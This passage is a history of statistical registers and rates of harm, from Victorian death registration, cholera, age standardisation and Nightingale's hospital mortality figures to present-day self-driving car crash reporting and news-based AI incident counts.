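Parliament tried to close these gaps by making more people responsible for reporting. The *Births and Deaths Registration Act 1874* required someone to report every live birth to the registrar within 42 days. This duty fell to the father and mother or, if they failed, to the occupier of the house, anyone present at the birth and whoever had charge of the child. A doctor who had attended a dying patient now had to certify the cause of death. The registrar had to copy that cause into the register with the doctor's name, unless there had been an inquest. Anyone who failed without a reasonable excuse to supply a certificate, or wilfully refused to answer the registrar's questions, could be fined up to forty shillings.

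A change in reporting rules can look like a change in health. If the share of births on the register rose from 94 to 99 per cent, infant mortality in the table above would appear to fall from 160 to about 152 per 1,000, even if just as many infants died. The Registrar-General anticipated this problem. In the General Register Office's *Thirty-seventh Annual Report on the Registration of Births, Deaths, and Marriages*, he wrote that this was the last year under the old Acts, so its figures could be strictly compared with earlier ones, and that he would discuss the effects of the new law in his next report. There was probably no sudden jump in registration. The later estimates show the registration of births improving steadily from the 1840s and becoming more or less complete by 1880, so the Act may have finished a process already well under way.

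Rumsey welcomed the compulsory registration of births but opposed forcing doctors to certify deaths, partly because the state was not going to pay them and partly because he thought compulsion would produce worse information. The Registrar-General had shared this second concern in 1845, when he declined to pursue the few doctors who refused to give causes of death because their answers would probably be of little value and might "mingle errors among the facts" that willing doctors supplied. Rumsey said that in Scotland, where certificates were already compulsory, the law forced a doctor to certify something, whether or not he wanted to disclose the truth. Someone reading the register can see that information is missing from a blank entry, but can't distinguish a guess written to avoid a fine from a careful diagnosis.

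The Act also made no provision for people who died without a doctor. No doctor could truthfully sign the certificate for them, and Parliament had not provided anyone else to investigate. The underlying weakness, which Rumsey had pointed out in 1859, was that nobody in the system had both the authority and the knowledge to check an entry. He thought fewer than ten of the 624 superintendent registrars were known as men of science. None of the 624 had the power to revise a medical certificate, even one that contradicted the records of the hospital where the patient had died.

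He proposed giving every district a medical officer trained in law and public health. The officer would check the registration of births and deaths, investigate any death with a missing or doubtful certificate, and refer suspicious cases to the coroner. Doctors would send the officer their certificates folded and sealed, so that the family could not read them and the doctors could be frank. The officer would also collect records of illness, publish the results locally and send them to London.

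Spread over the 624 existing districts, 50,000 uncertified deaths a year would come to about 80 per district, or three every two weeks. One officer could have looked into that many, though the other duties would have added considerable work. Parliament did not create the post, and Rumsey did not think the new medical officers of health could replace it.

He also wanted a register of sickness, which the Act did not provide. He argued that better nursing and medicine could keep sickly people alive longer, so that a town's death rate fell while the amount of illness in it rose. He had little evidence that this was happening, and he mixed the argument with alarm about weak parents having weak children. But the statistical point is sound. A count of deaths includes only the most serious result of a harm, and most people affected by a diffuse harm will not die of it.

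Some of Rumsey's most convincing examples concern the population figures. In the first quarter of 1871, just before a new census, the Registrar-General published death rates based on estimates carried forward from 1861. The estimate for Portsmouth was 125,464 people, but the census found 113,569. For Bristol, the estimate was 173,364 and the census figure was 182,552. The published rates were 16.6 deaths per 1,000 in Portsmouth and 27.3 in Bristol, a gap of 10.7. With the correct populations, the rates were 18.3 and 25.9, a gap of 7.6. Over the whole of 1871 the gap was less than 4, because the rates for a single quarter are an unreliable guide to those for the year.

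Rumsey dedicated the book to Farr, a friend of forty years, and called the Registrar-General's publications the first textbooks of public health. He wanted better registers, and would have been dismayed if anyone had used his criticisms to argue for ending them. His criticisms suggest that a reporting mandate also needs a paid, independent checker who investigates doubtful entries and regularly estimates how many entries are missing.

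### The Montreal dispute

In Canada, a reformer's loose use of death rates nearly discredited his cause. Philip Carpenter, an English clergyman, visited Montreal in the spring of 1859 to lecture on sanitation and temperance. *A Public Health Controversy in 19th Century Canada* (Bellhouse and Genest, 2005) describes how he spent the week between two lectures touring the city and collecting figures. He found a winter's worth of manure in the streets, and houses where human waste had piled up for years. He then announced that 39 of every 1,000 people in Montreal died each year, compared with 35 in Liverpool when it was the unhealthiest city in Britain and 40,000 of its people lived in cellars.

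Two newspapers took up Carpenter's call for reform, but little happened until a cholera scare in 1866. By then he had settled in the city, and he helped found the Montreal Sanitary Association. Its president was William Workman, a future mayor, and its council included Wilfrid Laurier, a young lawyer and future prime minister. Carpenter published longer analyses in 1866 and 1869, and claimed that the Association had already saved 470 children's lives.

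His critic was Andrew Watt, an obscure bookkeeper who seems to have worked for an insurance company. Newspapers had turned down Watt's letters for years, perhaps because of their tone. In one published in 1861, he called Carpenter's first essay the worst in existence. He finally got a proper hearing in 1869 with a series of articles, which he reprinted as a pamphlet.

Watt first objected to the data. Quebec had no civil registration, so Carpenter relied on church registers and a census that officials distrusted. The 1851 census had counted many thousands more children under one than there had been births in the previous year. Carpenter at first estimated the population in later years by adding births and subtracting deaths, which left out everyone who had moved to Montreal. Because the city was growing mainly through immigration, this made his population estimate too low and his death rate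 too high.

His more important complaint was that Carpenter used crude death rates, which divide all deaths by the whole population without adjusting for age. Montreal's birth rate was nearly double London's, and about a sixth of Montreal's people were under five, compared with a ninth of London's.

Suppose that in each of two cities, 100 of every 1,000 children under five die each year, and 15 of every 1,000 people aged five or over. If children under five make up a sixth of the population in one city and a ninth in the other, the crude death rates will be 29 and 24 per 1,000, even though the cities are equally healthy. These death rates are invented, but the difference between the two cities is larger than the one Carpenter reported between Montreal and Liverpool.

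Carpenter had also implied that immigration lowered the death rate by increasing the population. Chadwick had made the same mistake, and had also argued that immigrants tended to be young, unmarried and healthy. Watt attacked this reasoning too, because young immigrants marry and have children, and where many infants die, the extra births can push the crude death rate up. Farr had worked out the conditions for this in a report published in 1844, so Carpenter could have known about it.

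Watt concluded that Montreal was healthier than London and that a smaller share of its babies died. Bellhouse and Genest judge his criticisms correct. His ranking of the cities is less secure, because it relied on records he had shown to be defective. Watt counted about 36 burials a year for every 1,000 residents, including stillbirths. Both men therefore agreed that a great many people were dying, but they disagreed about whether dirt was the cause.

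Carpenter replied politely and accepted some corrections, but he kept defending the crude rate as the standard method, although British statisticians had been warning against it for years. He had better evidence in the monthly death counts. Over twelve years, deaths among people older than twelve stayed fairly level from month to month, while deaths among younger children rose steeply every summer. That comparison did not require an accurate census or a healthier city to compare with, because the number of children in Montreal hardly changed between January and July. It showed that something seasonal was killing children, but it did not prove that filth was to blame, because summer brings heat as well as the smell of thawed manure.

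Carpenter lost support despite the stronger evidence. When an alderman demanded an answer to Watt, Mayor Workman said that Carpenter had only read his statements to the Association, which was not responsible for them. As the public came to understand the criticisms and Carpenter kept repeating his figures, his own association abandoned him. Anyone who publishes a rate of harm should publish the counts by age and month alongside it, and let a hostile expert examine the comparison before a campaign depends on it.

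### Cholera and height above the Thames

Farr made his own mistake about cholera, although his arithmetic was sound. The epidemic of 1848–49 was England's first cholera epidemic after civil registration began. Farr's report on it, which *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation* reprints in shortened form, gives 53,293 deaths from cholera in 1849 and another 18,887 from diarrhoea. He could not clearly distinguish cholera from diarrhoea, or the new "Asiatic" cholera from the milder summer illness that doctors called English cholera. His clerks therefore counted a death as cholera if the entry used that word.

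The report had almost four hundred pages of statistics, including daily deaths in every county and total deaths in each of 2,189 sub-districts. During the epidemic, London's registrars had reported deaths every week, and every day at its height, with notes on the state of the street or house. According to Farr, these notes helped direct the authorities to some of the worst nuisances straight away.

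In London, Farr found that the death rate from cholera fell with height above the Thames. In districts less than 20 feet above high water, 102 of every 10,000 inhabitants died. The figure was 34 between 40 and 60 feet, and 8 in Hampstead, at about 350 feet. This pattern fitted Farr's existing belief, shared by most sanitary reformers, that disease came from miasma, the foul air given off by rotting matter. He expected this air to be thickest near the river.

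*Simulating long-term impacts of mortality shocks* (2021) says that this finding later proved false, but only the explanation was wrong. Low-lying districts did have more cholera, because more of their people drank water contaminated with sewage.

Differences in water could produce a pattern that looked like an effect of height. In another invented example, cholera kills 100 of every 10,000 people who drink foul water and 10 of every 10,000 who drink clean water, wherever they live. If 80 per cent of people near the river and 10 per cent of people on the hill drink foul water, cholera will kill 82 of every 10,000 people near the river and 19 of every 10,000 on the hill. The death rate falls steeply with height, even though height makes no difference to anyone's risk. To separate the two explanations, someone had to compare people who lived at the same height but drank different water.

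The London doctor John Snow did this during the next epidemic, in 1854. He is better known for his map of cholera deaths in Soho, which *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023) reproduces. The deaths clustered around a pump in Broad Street, and Snow took this as evidence that its water was contaminated. But a believer in miasma could have answered that people who used the same pump also breathed the same air.

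South London provided a better test. Two companies piped water there, often along the same streets, so neighbours who breathed the same air could be drinking different water. The Lambeth company had recently moved its intake upstream, away from London's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company still drew from the dirty part of the river. The death registers gave Snow the addresses of people who had died of cholera, and he found out which company supplied each house. In the first seven weeks of the epidemic, there were 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by Lambeth. These totals include some areas that only one company served, so they do not remove every difference between the two groups of houses. Even so, height or air seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than eight to one.

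Farr helped collect this evidence by having registrars in south London note the water supply of houses where people had died. He gradually accepted Snow's view. When cholera returned in 1866, he used the registers to trace an outbreak in east London to a single company's water.

*Accountability Infrastructure* (2023) points out that reformers often used the miasma theory to justify the most successful early efforts to clean up streets and hospitals. Although the theory was wrong, removing filth did eliminate some of the sources of infection. But the theory also made it seem sensible to flush London's sewage into the Thames, so the mistake about the cause had practical consequences even though Farr's figures were good.

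Snow could test Farr's explanation because the registers recorded an address for each death, regardless of what Farr believed about air. A register of diffuse harms should keep enough detail about each case for someone with a different theory to regroup the cases and test it. Farr had made a similar point in his report, asking readers to rely fully on the number of deaths but to treat the opinions in the local notes only as suggestions for further inquiry.

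## Disputes over comparison: average age at death and hospital death rates

People who agreed on how many had died, and of what, could still disagree about whether the number was high, because that depended on what they compared it with. English statisticians argued about which comparison to use, for towns in the 1840s and for hospitals in the 1860s.

### Manchester labourers and Rutland gentry

Edwin Chadwick's 1842 report, *The Sanitary Condition of the Labouring Population of Great Britain*, had a chapter on how long people of different classes lived. He calculated the average age at death for each class in each place. It was 17 for labourers in Manchester and 52 for the gentry of Rutland, a small farming county.

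*Edwin Chadwick and the Poverty of Statistics* (Hanley, 2002) traces these figures to a dispute about poverty. William Alison, a professor of medicine at Edinburgh, thought destitution did more than filth to spread fever. To show he was wrong, Chadwick compared people of the same class in different places. Farm labourers in Rutland were among the worst-paid workers in the country, but their average age at death was twice that of Manchester factory workers, who earned at least twice as much. The Manchester gentry died at the same average age as the Rutland labourers. Chadwick concluded that where people lived mattered more than what they earned.

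Chadwick defended average age at death as a measure at the Statistical Society of London in December 1843. The usual alternative was the crude death rate, which people often inverted to estimate the average length of life. If 1 person in 50 died each year, they took the average life to be 50 years. Chadwick pointed out that this works only in a stationary population, one whose size and age make-up do not change, and that England's population was not stationary.

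At the society's next meeting, on 15 January 1844, the actuary F. G. P. Neison replied that the average age at death was not a fair test either, because no two places have "the same distribution of population as to ages" (quoted in Keiding and Clayton, 2014, *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*). In the following invented example, people of the same age run the same risk in both towns.

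| Age | Deaths per 1,000 people, both towns | Average age of those who die | Mill town: people | Mill town: deaths | Market town: people | Market town: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 80 | 1 | 2,000 | 160 | 1,000 | 80 |
| 5 to 59 | 10 | 35 | 7,500 | 75 | 7,500 | 75 |
| 60 and over | 70 | 70 | 500 | 35 | 1,500 | 105 |
| All ages | | | 10,000 | 270 | 10,000 | 260 |

The average age at death is 19 in the mill town and 39 in the market town. The mill town's average is lower only because it has more small children and fewer old people, so nobody would live longer by moving from one town to the other.

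Chadwick's measure can also miss a real difference in death rates. If the death rate doubled at every age in the mill town, 540 people would die in a year instead of 270, but their average age would still be 19. The calculation uses only the dead and leaves out the number of people living in the town. The average age of the people in news reports about chatbot harm would have the same problem, because it would depend heavily on the ages of the people who use chatbots.

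### Direct and indirect standardisation

Neison proposed two ways to remove the effect of age, and apparently worked out both over Christmas. In *direct standardisation*, the statistician applies each town's death rates to the same standard population:

standardised death rate = sum over all ages of (standard population of that age × town's death rate at that age) ÷ total standard population

The standard population in the example could be the two towns combined, which have 3,000 children under five, 15,000 people aged 5 to 59 and 2,000 older people. At the mill town's death rates, 240, 150 and 140 of them would die, a total of 530, or 26.5 per 1,000. The market town's rates give the same result. Neison also applied the method to Chadwick's measure, by calculating what the average age at death in each district would have been if it had London's population. With the combined population as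 the standard, the average age at death is 29 in both towns.

*Indirect standardisation* works the other way round. It applies a standard set of death rates to the town's own population, which gives an expected number of deaths, and then compares this with the actual number:

standardised mortality ratio = actual deaths ÷ sum over all ages of (townspeople of that age × standard death rate at that age)

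At the market town's death rates, the mill town would be expected to have 160 + 75 + 35 = 270 deaths. It has 270, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1. If the mill town's death rates doubled at every age, the ratio would rise to 2, but the average age at death would not change. Farr calculated expected deaths in the same way from the healthy districts' death rates, but he subtracted them from the actual deaths to find the excess instead of dividing.

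The indirect method is useful when records are poor, because it needs only the total number of deaths in the town, not the ages of those who died. Keiding and Clayton give an example from 1905, when English birth records did not include the mother's age. Statisticians studying the falling birth rate applied Swedish birth rates for each age to English women of that age, then compared the expected births with the actual ones. A body that received complaints about an AI system without the complainants' ages could do something similar if it knew the ages of the system's users.

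The drawback appears when someone compares two ratios. Suppose a healthier country has death rates of 50, 8 and 60 per 1,000 in the three age groups. At those rates, the mill town would have 190 deaths and the market town 200, so their ratios are 1.42 and 1.30. The mill town looks less healthy, even though the two towns have identical death rates at every age. This happens because both towns lose 60 per cent more of their small children than the healthier country but only 17 per cent more of their old people, and the mill town has more small children. The ratios are therefore fair for comparing each town with the standard, but not for comparing the towns with each other. According to Keiding and Clayton, the statistician Udny Yule criticised this use of the indirect method in 1934, ninety years after Neison proposed the method.

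Official statisticians were slow to adopt direct standardisation. William Ogle, who succeeded Farr, began using it routinely in the Registrar-General's report of 1883, with the 1881 census population as his standard.

### Why Chadwick used deaths alone

Neison's methods require the number of living people at each age, and nobody had those numbers for Chadwick's classes. In August 1840 Chadwick asked the General Register Office for deaths broken down by class, but the office did not sort them that way. He therefore asked people with local knowledge to identify the class of each person who had died. William Baker of Derby filled in a table by "the rank or occupation of the deceased". Chadwick sent similar requests to Poor Law clerks in Liverpool and London's East End and offered to cover their expenses. His comparisons covered more than 25,000 deaths, and Hanley found that most of the data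 came from local informants.

Hanley argues that historians have been too hard on Chadwick, because his only alternative to a flawed measure was to say nothing about class. In 1887 Farr's assistant Noel Humphreys could still find practically no trustworthy information on the death rates of different classes.

Other measures used at the time were no better. In the report published in 1840, Farr appears to have calculated the length of life in town and country by inverting crude death rates, a method whose flaw Chadwick described three years later. Farr's figures were 50 years in the country and 37 in towns. In the same paper in which he criticized Chadwick, Neison said his criticism applied equally to crude death rates, which Farr had used to compare the healthiness of places. The problem was also unfamiliar when Chadwick wrote, since one historian considers Neison's paper the first recorded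 description of it.

Chadwick even thought it an advantage that infant deaths lowered his average, because infants suffered most from bad conditions. Their effect on the average was large. Snow, in *On the comparative mortality of large towns and rural districts*, a paper read in 1853, said that somewhat more than 40 per cent of deaths in London were of children under five. But the number of infant deaths depends on how many infants there are as well as on the danger to each. In the invented example, twice as many small children die in the mill town only because twice as many live there.

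Hanley's defence explains why Chadwick used the measure, but the comparison between Manchester and Rutland is still flawed. A fast-growing factory town has many young families and few old people, so its average age at death would be lower than the countryside's even if people in both places were equally healthy. This error favoured Chadwick's side of the argument with Alison.

Chadwick's narrower comparisons were stronger. Robert Baker sent him figures on textile workers in two neighbouring parishes near Bradford, who had the same work, hours, wages and kind of factory but died at different ages. The two groups probably had more similar age structures than Manchester and Rutland, though Chadwick could not check. In Bath, the middle classes died at about the same average age as farmers in the neighbouring county of Wiltshire. This helped him argue against the common belief that all cities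 were bound to be unhealthy, a belief that made local people reluctant to admit that any of their deaths were preventable.

Researchers who have reports of AI failures but no figures on how much the AI is used are in much the same position as Chadwick. They too can make their comparisons more reliable by choosing groups that are likely to be alike, such as pupils in two neighbouring schools.

### Danish doctors

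Adjusting for age does not remove other differences between groups. In 1851 Neison published a study of people with "intemperate habits", 357 of whom had died over a combined 6,111.5 years of life. At the general population's death rates for their ages, 110 would have died, so they died at more than three times the expected rate. Neison blamed strong drink and may well have been right, but heavy drinkers may also have had different jobs or lived in less healthy places, and he did not allow for that when calculating the expected deaths.

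Harald Westergaard, a Danish economist and statistician, showed in 1882 how much this could matter. He counted the deaths of Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870, then calculated two age-adjusted numbers of expected deaths. One used the death rates of men in the whole country, and the other used the rates of men in the same type of district.

| | Years of life observed | Actual deaths | Expected at national rates | Expected at district rates |
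|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 7,127 | 108 | 98 | 156 |
| Provincial towns | 9,556.5 | 159 | 143 | 183 |
| Rural districts | 4,213.5 | 74 | 60 | 53 |
| Whole country | 20,897 | 341 | 301 | 392 |

The doctors had 13 per cent more deaths than expected when compared with all Danish men, but 13 per cent fewer when compared with men in the same type of district. Death counts of this size vary by about 20 through chance, so either result alone would have looked fairly convincing.

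The two answers differ because the doctors spent four fifths of their years in Copenhagen or a provincial town, where men of any occupation died younger. National death rates therefore gave too low a figure for the doctors' expected deaths, which made some of the danger of town life look like a danger of being a doctor. Westergaard advised dividing the figures into smaller and smaller groups until further division no longer changed the result.

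This advice has limits. Small groups have few deaths, so chance affects their death rates more. The right comparison also depends on the question. To find out whether medical work is bad for a person's health, it makes sense to compare doctors with their neighbours. But if becoming a doctor usually means moving to Copenhagen, a young man who chooses the profession also takes on the city's health risks, and the national comparison includes them.

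Doctors in Copenhagen had 31 per cent fewer deaths than other men there, while rural doctors had 40 per cent more than other rural men. Someone who saw even the better total, 341 deaths against 392, but not these separate figures would conclude that doctors were healthier than their neighbours and miss that rural doctors were worse off.

### A death rate of 91 per cent

Florence Nightingale argued in *Notes on Hospitals* (1863) that badly sited, crowded and airless hospitals were killing their patients. She had become famous for nursing soldiers in the Crimean War, and had worked with Farr since her return. To support her case, she printed a table based on figures in his latest annual report. For each of 106 hospitals, the table divided the year's deaths by the number of patients on 8 April 1861, used as an estimate of the average for the year. Here the two infirmaries in Margate, a seaside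 town, are combined.

| Hospitals | Patients on 8 April 1861 | Deaths in 1861 | Deaths per 100 patients present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 in London | 4,214 | 3,828 | 90.84 |
| 12 in large towns | 1,870 | 1,555 | 83.16 |
| 25 county and important provincial | 2,248 | 886 | 39.41 |
| 30 others | 1,136 | 457 | 40.23 |
| 13 naval and military | 3,000 | 470 | 15.67 |
| 2 infirmaries in Margate | 241 | 31 | 12.86 |

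In *100 Apples Divided by 15 Red Herrings*, a history of the argument that followed, Iezzoni (1996) puts the average death rate for rural hospitals at 13 per cent. In Nightingale's table, only the Margate infirmaries had a rate that low, and the rate for county hospitals was 39 per cent.

The figure of 90.84 is correct as the number of deaths per 100 occupied beds, and Nightingale explained that there was a death in nearly every London hospital bed during the year. But she headed the column "Mortality per Cent. on Inmates", and two pages later she described the lowest rates as percentages of "the cases treated", which they were not. Her readers could easily make the same mistake. *Notices of Books*, a column in the English Woman's Journal, reported in February 1864 that nearly every bed became a death-bed before the year ended, without mentioning how many other patients had left the same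 bed alive.

Farr reported that patients at St Thomas's Hospital in London stayed for 39 days on average. At that rate, a bed in constant use takes 365 ÷ 39, or about 9.4 patients a year. The 4,214 London beds would have taken about 39,400 patients, and 3,828 deaths among them is 9.7 per cent. In general:

deaths per admission = deaths per occupied bed in a year × average stay in days ÷ 365

Iezzoni gives the same figure, 9.7 per cent, as the death rate per admission in the general wards of 14 London hospitals in 1861. The match is partly luck, because the sets of hospitals differed and not all of Iezzoni's kept patients as long as St Thomas's. The Statistical Society put the average stay in 14 London hospitals in 1863 at 30 days, which would give 7.5 per cent per admission. Either way, the rate per admission is about a tenth of the rate per bed.

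A death rate of about 10 per cent was ordinary for the period. *Clinical Review, and Hospital Reports* gives 1,622 deaths in 13,870 cases at the London Hospital over the six years to 1833, or 12 per cent. According to *From Sick Bed to Death Bed?*, the share of patients who died in Amsterdam's hospitals varied between about 10 and 15 per cent in the second half of the century, and mostly followed changes in the health of the city's population.

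Doctors ridiculed Farr's method in the medical press. An anonymous reviewer compared it to dividing a hundred apples by fifteen red herrings. John Bristowe, a London physician, used the same method to calculate recoveries and got rates of 899.5 to 953 per cent. Timothy Holmes, a surgeon, found a hospital where the death rate by this method would be 130 per cent. These results make sense as rates per bed, though they would be absurd as shares of patients. A rate of 130 per cent means that, on average, there was one death per bed about every nine months.

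The critics were right that Farr's figure misled people, but correcting the denominator would not have made London's hospitals look as safe as the county ones. London's death rate was 2.3 times as high. If patients stayed equally long in both, dividing deaths by admissions would have reduced both rates by the same factor and kept that ratio. The critics therefore needed another explanation for the gap.

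### Sicker patients and unreliable records

They argued that London's hospitals took sicker people. One of them compared the "apple-cheeked farm-laborers" who came to a country hospital, probably with rheumatism and sore legs, with the wizened mechanics of Soho. Many provincial hospitals refused anyone who was dying or had tuberculosis or a fever, while city hospitals took everyone. Death rates also depended on patients' ages. One doctor had found that among fever patients between 20 and 60, the risk of death rose by 34 per cent with every ten years of age, so it was about three times as high at 60 as at 20.

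Differences like these could have produced the whole gap. Suppose that 2 per cent of mild cases and 30 per cent of severe cases die, whichever hospital they go to. If 30 per cent of a hospital's patients are severe cases, 10.4 per cent of its patients will die. If only 10 per cent are severe, 4.8 per cent will die. One hospital's death rate is more than twice the other's, although the two are equally good. As with age, the remedy is to calculate expected deaths separately for mild and severe cases. But hospitals had not recorded severity in any uniform way, so nobody could do this for the 106 hospitals in the table.

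The main critics worked in city hospitals, so they had an interest in this explanation. But Nightingale had already conceded much of it. She wrote in her book that hospitals receive patients who differ in age, disease and condition, and that it would be "most fallacious" to judge by mortality alone. She nevertheless called the table's results "quite reliable". She had also heard rising death rates attributed to a hospital's growing fame, and remarked that this could only mean more people went there to die because so many had died there already.

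Farr replied, without answering the attacks on his arithmetic, that dividing deaths by admissions was less correct because it ignored time. Patients rarely entered hospital at the start of an illness, and many left before it was over. A larger share of patients' deaths would therefore occur inside St Thomas's, where the average stay was 39 days, than inside two Dublin hospitals where it was 27. Nightingale had known hospitals to discharge incurable patients who died in another hospital within a day or two, which lowered the first hospital's death rate and raised the second's. Hospitals also disagreed about which deaths to count. Most included people who were dead on arrival, but some excluded anyone who died within 24 hours. Farr thought there would be few disputes if hospitals supplied accurate figures.

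His objection was sound, but his own measure was unfair in a different way. Suppose two hospitals each lose 10 of every 100 patients, but one keeps patients for 20 days and the other for 40. The first will have about 183 deaths a year for every 100 beds and the second 91, so the hospital that sends patients home sooner looks twice as dangerous. A fairer method, which Iezzoni describes in modern use, is to follow every patient for a fixed period after admission, such as 30 days, and count deaths wherever they happen. This requires tracing patients after they leave.

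Another approach was to compare patients who had the same treatment. The physician James Simpson found that a far larger share of amputation patients died in hospitals than in country practice, and Nightingale also thought that surgical cases were a better test than total deaths. Comparing such patients reduces the difference in severity but doesn't remove it, since a surgeon may amputate a leg because of a crushing accident or a slow disease.

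By 1865 Farr had accepted a different calculation, or at least had stopped insisting on his own. The Statistical Society, of which he was treasurer, published hospital death rates for 1863 using this formula:

death rate = deaths in the year ÷ (admissions + patients at the start of the year − patients at the end)

The denominator is the number of patients whose stay ended during the year, whether they left or died, so it includes every death.

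*Revisiting Nightingale's vision to assess the outcomes of hospital treatment* (Street, 2021) describes how Nightingale designed standard forms to improve hospital records, and how an international congress of statisticians recommended them in 1860. London hospitals began publishing their figures annually in 1862, and by 1866 the series covered 29 hospitals across England. It then ended because a committee of the Royal College of Surgeons objected to the cost and doubted that hospitals using the same form were recording the same things. That doubt was reasonable, but stopping publication removed the chance to test it. Nightingale's book remained in use, and Iezzoni says that hospitals widely adopted its designs and that fewer patients died as a result, but that the exaggerated view of city hospitals as deadly places also survived for more than a century.

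Statisticians still argue about hospital death rates. Harvard Gazette's *Mixed messages* (2010) reports a study in which four methods of calculating them gave very different results. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* notes that standardised mortality ratios vary by about 60 per cent across British hospitals, and questions whether quality of care could explain so large a difference. One source of error is that a hospital that records its patients' other illnesses more thoroughly will seem to have sicker patients, which raises its expected deaths and lowers its ratio. An AI company could lower its own ratio in the same way if it supplied the information on how vulnerable its users were.

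Publishing death rates can also change who gets treated. Street cites research finding that public report cards on heart surgery reduced deaths but also led to the selection of low-risk patients. When risk-adjusted death rates were published for 30 surgeons from 2001, deaths fell without any such selection. Adjusting for risk may therefore protect patients as well as surgeons' reputations.

### People, time or episodes

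Farr and his critics used different denominators. Anyone calculating a rate of harm can divide by the number of people exposed, the time they were exposed, or the number of episodes, such as hospital admissions. A patient who goes into hospital three times in a year counts as one person but three episodes. If 10 of every 100 patients die, but hospitals first transfer each of those ten to another hospital, there will be 110 admissions and the death rate per admission will fall from 10 to 9.1 per cent, even though the same number of people die.

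The choice can change the size of a difference between two places. McDonald (2014), in *Florence Nightingale and her Crimean War Statistics*, gives figures for British army hospitals in Turkey in February 1855. At Koulali, 302 soldiers died, with an average of 648 patients present and 581 cases treated during the month. At Scutari, 1,027 died, with 3,530 present and 2,531 treated. Koulali's death rate was 60 per cent higher than Scutari's per patient present, but only 28 per cent higher per case treated. (Here the two denominators are fairly close, because few beds can take more than one patient in a month when stays are long.)

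The word "patients" can leave a rate's denominator unclear. Iezzoni gives an example of two health plans that each have 10,000 older women as members. In each plan, 5,000 saw their doctor during the year and 4,000 had a breast scan. One plan reports a screening rate of 40 per cent because it divides by all 10,000 women, while the other reports 80 per cent because it divides by the 5,000 who saw a doctor.

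The best denominator depends on how the harm happens. If foul air in a ward made patients ill, each extra day there would add to the danger, and a rate based on time would show it. Surgical risk comes with each operation, so a rate per episode is better. But neither rate gives the number of people harmed, which for a diffuse harm can be very different from what either rate suggests.

Suppose that hiring software wrongly rejects 1 in every 100 applications and each applicant applies for 100 jobs. If the errors fall at random, about 63 per cent of applicants will be wrongly rejected at least once, most of them only once or twice. But if the software makes all its errors on the same kind of person, 1 per cent of applicants will be wrongly rejected all 100 times and everyone else will never be. The error rate per application is 1 per cent in both cases. A register would need to record which applications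 came from the same person to distinguish a small nuisance for most applicants from the complete exclusion of a few. Rates per chatbot conversation raise the same problem.

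## Self-driving cars: reported crashes and miles driven

Harm from self-driving cars is easier to express as a rate than harm from any other AI system. American regulators require companies to report crashes, which researchers can divide by miles driven and compare with the rate for human drivers. Crashes are not a diffuse harm, because each one has a time, a place and usually a damaged vehicle, and people can notice it without a national total. But the official records are unusually complete, so researchers can use them to test how well counts based on news reports work.

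### What companies must report

California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions since 2014. For most of that time, *Reporting Collisions*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, gave them ten days to report any collision that damaged property or injured someone. They also reported their test mileage every year. The collision rule covered cars with testing permits, not those in full commercial service.

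New rules replaced these on 28 April 2026. Collision reports now follow the federal timetable, according to *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Companies must report mileage monthly for testing and quarterly for commercial service, with the first quarterly reports due by 30 September. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* allows these limits "when necessary for public safety", a much looser test than the 23 deaths per 1,000 in the Act of 1848.

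In 2021, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first ordered companies to report crashes. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before impact. A company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Companies report less serious crashes monthly, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Companies that report late or untruthfully risk a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

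The order also covers driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human stays attentive. These records are less complete because most of the cars are privately owned, and the manufacturer may never hear about a crash. A company whose cars transmit crash data automatically can therefore appear to have more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. The 2025 version stopped requiring reports of crashes where the only consequence was that one of these cars needed towing. Consumer Reports' *transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this change.

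Earlier versions of the order covered any physical contact involving fully self-driving cars, however slight. The $1,000 threshold would have reduced the number of reports in June 2025 even if the cars had driven as before.

The main gap in the crash data is fleet size and mileage, which companies do not have to report to NHTSA. The agency's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that its totals are not adjusted for either. NHTSA wanted the reports so it could find defective vehicles, which does not require a crash rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise accepts the reports as a way to watch for incidents but not to compare risks. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors publish little or nothing.

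### A test of news-based counts

Abraham and colleagues tested the AI Incident Database against collisions that companies had reported to the California DMV. They compared monthly counts from January 2019 to February 2025, using the database's 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles, which were based on 565 news reports. The paper gives the period as 85 months, but those dates span only 74.

The two counts hardly rose and fell together, as they would have if journalists had covered a small but steady share of collisions. The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so either count accounts for only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the other. Allowing two months for news to appear raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

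The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents to a persistent problem, using each record separately. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, or 13 of the 85. Some matches will happen by luck, and from how often each phase appeared, the researchers expected 9.7 per cent, or about 8 months. A measure called Cohen's kappa gives the agreement beyond luck as a share of the most there could be:

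kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. One reason for the low score is that the database had no incidents in 46 of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month, so those 46 months could not match. But only 13 of the other 39 months matched.

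The news record also lacked most of the lasting changes in California's figures. A statistical program found such changes in the DMV's count in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. In the news record, it found only those in February 2021 and November 2024, plus one in October 2022 that was not in the DMV's records. The researchers think the missing changes probably reflect the disruption of testing during the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company.

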